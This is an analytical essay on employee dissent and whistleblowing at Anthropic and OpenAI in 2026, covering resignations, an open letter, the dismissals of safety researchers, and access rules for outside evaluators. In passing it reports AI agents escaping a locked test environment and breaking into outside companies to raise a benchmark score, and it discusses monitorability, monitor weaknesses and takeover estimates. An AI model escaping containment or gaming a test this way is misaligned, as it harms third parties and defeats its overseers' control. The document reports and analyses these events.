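Defenders of the community can point out that people criticise Anthropic on the forums all the time, and that many others read and answer them. The critics are not all on the fringe. Two days after Anthropic published its filing, Mowshowitz, one of the most widely read writers on AI, complained that the filing played down the danger "quite a lot". Carlsmith told readers that Anthropic, his new employer, might help cause human extinction, although he had shown the post to its communications staff before publication. His agreement with the company requires its approval only for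 writing about his work there.

This makes it hard to believe that Anthropic has silenced the community, but it is compatible with a smaller effect. Suppose 100 people have a serious complaint about the company, and 40 of them have a job, shares or friends there. If half of the other 60 speak up but only a quarter of the 40 do, readers will see 40 complaints and may conclude that everyone feels free to speak. If the 40 had been as willing to speak as the others, there would have been ten more complaints, and those might have come from the people who knew most.

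Carlsmith's frankness also has limits. He wrote that he would not feel obliged either to defend Anthropic or to speak out whenever he disagreed with it. Employees of most organisations behave this way, and one who publicly objected to every decision would soon be of little use inside the organisation. So outsiders can't treat an employee's silence about a decision as approval.

An anonymous survey could ask staff, applicants and outsiders whether they had kept a criticism of Anthropic to themselves in the past year, and why. Alexander suggested something similar for AI researchers in 2019. If applicants and shareholders had withheld criticism no more often than everyone else, that would be good evidence against the charge that people stay quiet because of jobs and money.

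## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Nobody seems to have run such a survey. In September 2026, though, a resignation led several Anthropic employees to say under their own names what they thought of the company's prospects. On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic that day. He had spent three years working on pretraining, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In the first of his seven posts, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that that post had 169 million views by 13 September.

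### What Coxon claimed

Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". He said that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard them express fear in private. His colleagues could confirm or deny this account of their beliefs, although nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction.

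Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Coxon as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff had, but they expected no other company to act responsibly and so felt they had to reach superintelligence first. If he is right, Anthropic's concern about safety is one of its reasons for hurrying. Coxon thought no private company should take the last steps towards superintelligence on its own authority, and that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. He urged other researchers to consider whether to stay quiet or call for different conditions.

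Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. In Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it to, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought Anthropic's fear of OpenAI and China sometimes looked like "excessive paranoia". His statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" was therefore a judgement about strategy, and he did not support it with a particular incident of misconduct at Anthropic.

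Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its shares start to vest after six. paddo repeats a report that Coxon joined only in July, but either way he left before any of his shares vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", in answer to people who suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful.

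The answer is incomplete because Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. If frightening talk raises the value of AI companies, it should raise OpenAI's too, and he might also gain if his posts drove investors away from Anthropic. But he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly, and a ban on improving models would hurt both companies, so his remaining shares don't explain much of what he wrote.

### Hubinger and Marks

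Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

Hubinger was endorsing Coxon's claim about the end of the decade, little more than four years away, but the probability he gave was for the next ten years. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger may well think that the danger is concentrated in the next few years, but he doesn't say so in his reply. Nolan notes that machine-learning researchers gave similar numbers in a 2022 survey, in which the typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question was about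 losing control of AI. The survey questions set no deadline, so Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than the researchers'.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, posted his own summary and said he was writing in a personal capacity. According to Marks, developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise win. They have methods that nudge AI towards better behaviour, but none that robustly aligns it. "Insofar as there is a plan", he wrote, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

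That plan depends on every generation passing on the right goals. If each hand-over works 95% of the time and nobody can repair a failure, a series of ten would succeed only about 60% of the time. The odds are better if a later system can detect and correct an earlier mistake, and worse if a misaligned system hides its mistakes from the people checking it.

Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). On 13 September, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

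These replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about what people at Anthropic believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true, because colleagues at one company may not have reached it independently.

### What counts as dissent at Anthropic

Senior safety staff at Anthropic have said in public that AI might kill everyone and that the company has no adequate plan. They said so while Anthropic was preparing to go public, when a cautious employer might have wanted them to stay silent. This counts against the idea that employees' jobs and shares prevent all criticism of the company.

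Anthropic's leaders also say that AI is extremely dangerous, so an employee who believes this is hardly dissenting. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan went further, though he softened it by saying that the company was doing its best. Neither he nor Marks said in these posts that Anthropic should stop training models, or that a particular decision by its leaders was wrong. The company's response to an employee who did would better show how much disagreement it tolerates.

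The replies are also weak evidence about junior staff. Hubinger and Marks run teams and would be hard to replace. A recruit whose first shares vest in two months has more to lose and fewer people to defend her. Coxon was in roughly that position, and he made his criticisms as he left.

Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. They may know more, or may have joined when Anthropic was smaller and recruited mainly people who feared AI. They may also feel safer admitting their fears, in which case Marks would hear more worry from them even if junior staff were just as worried.

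Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that staff representing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst-case risk at the New York City Council's hearing on AI in October. Hubinger had posted an estimate on X four weeks earlier. Anthropic seems to let its researchers state personal estimates that its representatives don't offer as the company's own. Other companies may be stricter, and OpenAI's reasons for dismissing three safety researchers in October are in dispute.

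### The July letter

Coxon's colleagues had already taken a collective position that summer. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

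A week later, 1,134 employees of frontier companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison later put the number of signatures at 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

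Marks, who signed, wrote that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down", and that this was the letter's intent. The letter's wording is milder. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories asked for mechanisms to use in future and did not call for a change of pace now. People who wanted an immediate halt could sign it, as could people who thought slowing down would probably never be necessary, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many employees shared Coxon's view.

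### Sharma's resignation and the price of speaking

Mrinank Sharma, who joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its safeguards research team, had resigned in February 2026. He wrote in his farewell letter that "the world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises as well as from AI and bioweapons. Gizmodo mocked a footnote that referred readers to a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism".

Sharma also complained about Anthropic itself. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him as saying that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". This is closer than anything in Coxon's posts to an allegation about conduct inside the company, but the quoted passages give no example that an outsider could investigate.

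Employees who wanted to warn the public in 2026 paid very different prices for doing so.

| What they did | Who | What they put at risk | What made it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed a joint letter | More than 1,100 employees | Perhaps some goodwill at work | Senior executives signed too |
| Agreed with a critic while employed | Hubinger and Marks | Their jobs and any shares not yet vested | Senior posts, and a chief executive who soon agreed |
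| Resigned after about three years | Sharma | Future pay and any shares not yet vested | He had probably kept some shares |
| Resigned after four months | Coxon | Future pay and all his Anthropic shares | He still had OpenAI shares |

Coxon probably gave up more than the table shows, because he said he was leaving the industry altogether, which also ruled out well-paid jobs at rival companies. That sacrifice makes it hard to believe he was insincere. But people can sacrifice a great deal for a mistaken belief, so it is not evidence that AI will kill anyone.

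A protest that requires little sacrifice is more useful for finding out how many people hold an opinion. More than a thousand people signed the letter, and hardly any of them resigned over the same worry. Those who didn't resign may have been less worried than Coxon, may have thought, as Marks does, that their work would reduce the danger, or may have been waiting for shares to vest.

### Reach and criticism

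Sharma's letter reached about a million people, and Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 reached about six million. paddo thinks Coxon's spread so much further because people still working at the companies confirmed it. The blog uses Mowshowitz's term for this, a *preference cascade*. Unlike people in an information cascade, those in a preference cascade already hold an opinion and speak up once they see others doing so. Marks doesn't fit this description very well, since he had signed the July letter six weeks earlier.

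Lichtenberg thinks the public's mood mattered more. By September most Americans opposed a data centre in their area, so many readers were already hostile to AI companies. Lichtenberg adds that an early post can spread widely for trivial reasons, such as which accounts happen to share it first, and that the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma. Both explanations could be true. Hubinger replied so soon after the first post that it's impossible to tell from the view counts how much difference his reply made.

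Sceptics looking for signs of a campaign found that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Coxon had clearly arranged publicity in advance, as people with something to announce often do. It would matter more if somebody had paid him or written the posts for him, but paddo found the claims about funding weak. The claim that he was marketing for Anthropic is even weaker, since just before the company sold shares he told people it was behaving irresponsibly.

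An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) objected that posts like Coxon's leave people anxious and unsure what to do. This is only partly fair, because Coxon had suggested a temporary ban and spoken directly to researchers, though most of his readers could not act on either. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport was more shocked by the replies than by the resignation. Hubinger's estimate raises the question of why someone who accepts it would still work at Anthropic. Marks answered that he hopes to make such an outcome less likely.

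Others thought Coxon should have stayed at Anthropic. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) asks whether it would have been better to raise his worries inside the company, unless Anthropic was ignoring him completely. This argument is stronger for a safety researcher than for Coxon, who worked on making models more capable and hadn't been there long enough to have much influence. His departure probably didn't slow Anthropic much, since it could hire someone else. Most of the resignation's effect came from what he said and who agreed with him.

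### Testimony and proposed laws

On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, voluntarily and in person. He now gave his own forecast as well as his colleagues' beliefs. He said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He also said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer checked it very carefully. This claim about code is more specific than anything he had alleged in September, and an outside evaluator with access to a company's code reviews could test it.

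Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely under subpoena. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI had taken days to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face. The council was considering ten bills on AI, and its speaker, Julie Menin, said that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard". Menin invited other current and former employees to come forward, confidentially if they preferred, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). Confidentiality makes it easier to speak for people who aren't in a position to do what Coxon did.

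National politicians responded within about two days of the posts. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development when Coxon posted, so Coxon can't have prompted it, though he may have won it some attention. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later that month, and it has not become law.

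### Amodei's essays and the training delay

Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

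He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on limits, and governments to seek an agreement with China. Both of his reasons predated Coxon's posts, and he had signed the July letter, so Coxon should not be credited with changing his mind, though the resignation may have affected when he published.

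Amodei and Coxon disagreed about the remedy. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought that the head of the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares was the wrong person to decide how fast the race should go. Coxon had made a similar point about private companies. Amodei's proposal partly answers this objection, since evaluators can report what they find and he wanted governments to make his competitors give evaluators the same access. Anthropic sets its own pace until governments do so.

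On 30 November Amodei went further and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. The accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposed laws that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

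Anthropic gives something up by delaying, so a delay is better evidence of concern than another essay. But this delay is only six weeks, and Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

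## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the company and the researchers still disagree about why. OpenAI had two earlier disputes, in 2024, over what its employees could tell outsiders. About three weeks before the dismissals, Hubinger and Marks had publicly agreed with a critic of Anthropic while still working there.

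### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within days the company told former staff that it would not do so, and released most of them from the promise. The threat may still have kept some people quiet before then, but nobody knows how many.

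A month earlier, OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He recalled that when he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said he was told he would have received only a warning if he had not written a memo criticising the company's security.

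In June 2024, 13 people published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a letter that VentureBeat printed in full. Eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees. The signatories asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to let staff criticise the company openly. They also asked companies not to punish employees who made confidential information about risks public after those channels failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help much, because those laws mainly cover illegal conduct and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

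OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, adopted part of what the signatories wanted. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they reasonably believe their employer is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no other law. Catastrophe here means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers.

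Journalists and outside evaluators are not on SB 53's list of people an employee can tell, so someone who tells METR about a dangerous model is in a weaker position than someone who tells the attorney general. European Union law comes closer to the letter's last request. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it can protect people who go public after the authorities fail to act or when the danger is imminent.

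### The dismissals

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. METR published its report in late August. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

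All three also wanted OpenAI's models to remain *monitorable*, meaning that people can detect bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In July 2025 they had co-written a paper that recommended this method but warned that it was imperfect and might not last. On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model, and OpenAI suspected a leak. Astra's design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder to see.

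| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September | OpenAI's security staff reportedly ask the three to unlock their personal phones |
| 28 September to 1 October | OpenAI dismisses them |
| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal first reports the dismissals, and OpenAI comments |
| 8 October | The three publish a four-page letter to OpenAI |
| 9 October | OpenAI issues a longer statement |
| 22 October | The Journal reports on the phones and on private messages |
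| 16 November | OpenAI names four outside assessors |

The day of the dismissals is uncertain. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives 1 October. Korbak wrote on 8 October that they had happened "last week", which fits 1 October but also the three days before it.

In its first comment, OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 9 October it added that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust". It has not said publicly what the information was or who received it.

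The Journal later reported that security staff had found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*. OpenAI reportedly regarded Signal as unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, had worked with METR to test OpenAI's internal monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. Some contact with Redwood was therefore part of a project OpenAI had agreed to, but the public does not know whether the messages were about that project.

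### Where the accounts differ

The two sides disagree about most of the important points, but they agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after an internal investigation. Korbak's role as METR's contact also seems undisputed.

| Subject | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | A pattern of misconduct by all three, with no individual details | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was because of how he communicated with METR |
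| Wang | The same | OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email |
| Balesni | The same | He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its near-term interests |
| The article about Astra | Reportedly the start of the investigation | They deny leaking their concerns about monitoring to The Information |
| Contact with evaluators | OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR | It was part of their work |

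Wang said that the company had given her access to the recruiting email account, and that she had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department had not finished doing so. If so, OpenAI could have checked her story against its IT records. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI monitorable. The three wrote that he had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He evidently did share materials, so the dispute in his case may be about whether he removed enough detail or who had authorised him to share them.

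The two accounts may be more compatible than they look. Suppose 200 employees at a company discuss work on an unapproved app, and 20 of them deal with outside evaluators. After a leak about safety, the company searches only those 20 employees' phones and dismisses those it finds used the app. Each of them broke a rule, and the company can truthfully say that it dismissed nobody for raising concerns. But talking to evaluators made them much more likely to lose their jobs than the other 180 employees who used the app.

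To tell whether this happened at OpenAI, someone independent would have to read the investigation and find out how the company had treated other employees who broke the same rules. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if the company had dismissed people in sales or engineering for similar conduct. Without that comparison, the evidence doesn't strongly favour either side. The three have described what OpenAI told them in more detail than OpenAI has, but they may not have been told everything, and they have a stake in how the dismissals look.

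The three researchers were able to argue their case publicly in a letter about a week after losing their jobs. Publishing it would have been a much bigger financial risk under the exit agreements OpenAI used before May 2024.

### Why evaluators need people inside

An outside evaluator can ask for a log or a test result only if she knows it exists. Employees have to tell her which training run behaved strangely, which monitor the engineers don't trust and whether a chart leaves out the failures. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

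In its work with Redwood, METR reported weaknesses in an older version of OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed the ones that affected the version in use, but METR had not evaluated that claim. An evaluator in this position has to trust the company's claim or find an employee who will explain what changed.

How much evaluators learn therefore depends on how many employees can talk to them and how willing those employees are. If ten people know about a fault and each has an independent 20% chance of mentioning it, an evaluator who can talk to all of them has an 89% chance of hearing about it. If she can talk to only two of them, the chance falls to 36%. If a dismissal also frightens those two, so that each is half as likely to mention it, the chance falls to 19%.

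Anyone who shortened their timelines because of METR's November report on Anthropic was also relying on METR's access and on the employees who answered its questions.

Companies have good reasons to control these conversations. A rival could copy the design of an unreleased model, and an attacker could exploit a weakness in a monitoring system before anyone fixes it. OpenAI also had reason to be nervous because, according to Free Press Journal, the authorities had arrested one of its engineers only weeks earlier for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. An evaluator may even learn more under strict confidentiality, because a company will show more to people it trusts not to repeat it.

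Disappearing messages make that trust harder to maintain. They protect sensitive information if somebody steals a phone, but they also prevent the employer from checking what an employee shared and the employee from proving it was harmless. The AI safety community has long relied on informal conversations among people who know and trust one another. This informality suits a field of a few hundred researchers better than a company protecting technology that other companies, and possibly governments, want to steal.

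### Whether the dismissals silenced colleagues

In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They said employees were now afraid to speak. In her own post, Wang told staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

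OpenAI denied dismissing the three researchers over their safety warnings. AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes its statement that "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns". OpenAI also praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". It said its work required a high degree of trust. But it did not explain what the three had done, so other employees were left to guess what would lose them that trust.

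OpenAI's denial addresses its motives, but the letter is also about the effect on colleagues. Even if OpenAI had good reasons to dismiss the three, it could still have frightened others, especially staff who talk to METR and don't know exactly where the limit is. A clear written rule would reassure them more than a general promise, and OpenAI could easily publish one without revealing anything about the three.

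There is much less testimony from people who still work at OpenAI. Forlini reported that the argument continued inside the company after the dismissals, and that the three researchers wrote their letter partly in response to "various versions of events circulating" among staff. This suggests that some staff were not too afraid to speak, but people may tell colleagues things they would not tell an evaluator or a journalist. As at Anthropic, outsiders therefore can't treat public silence as approval.

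The culture the three wanted to defend may also have been less open than they remembered. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was already a "chilling effect" on employees trying to publish research on AGI risks, which fits what former staff told Transformer about how papers were vetted. He was talking about publication rather than conversations with evaluators, and he had left on bad terms. Still, if he was right, the dismissals would have worsened an existing problem.

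### New rules for outside assessors

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much narrower access. On 12 September, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later, before the dismissals, the company published principles for outside assessors, which included giving it time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

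OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, so the fear about METR had not come true. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods people use to control them.

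Conversations with employees are more restricted. If an engineer who is not on OpenAI's list of approved contacts wants to tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off during part of a training run, Apollo has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her. Apollo can publish what she says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, such as from monitoring records. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

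Apollo has kept the right to say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and to explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. That would warn readers that something is missing, but it would not help an engineer who does not want her employer to know she contacted an evaluator.

Von Arx complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme, which nobody had forced OpenAI to create, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise.

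The restrictions resemble what the three had warned about, but that doesn't show that the dismissals led to the restrictions. OpenAI was already writing rules for assessors in September, and a company that had just investigated a suspected leak would probably have wanted approved contacts whoever was responsible. It is unclear whether METR had freer access to staff during the summer. Publishing the terms from that period would show whether OpenAI had tightened its rules or had only failed to loosen them as much as Altman had promised.
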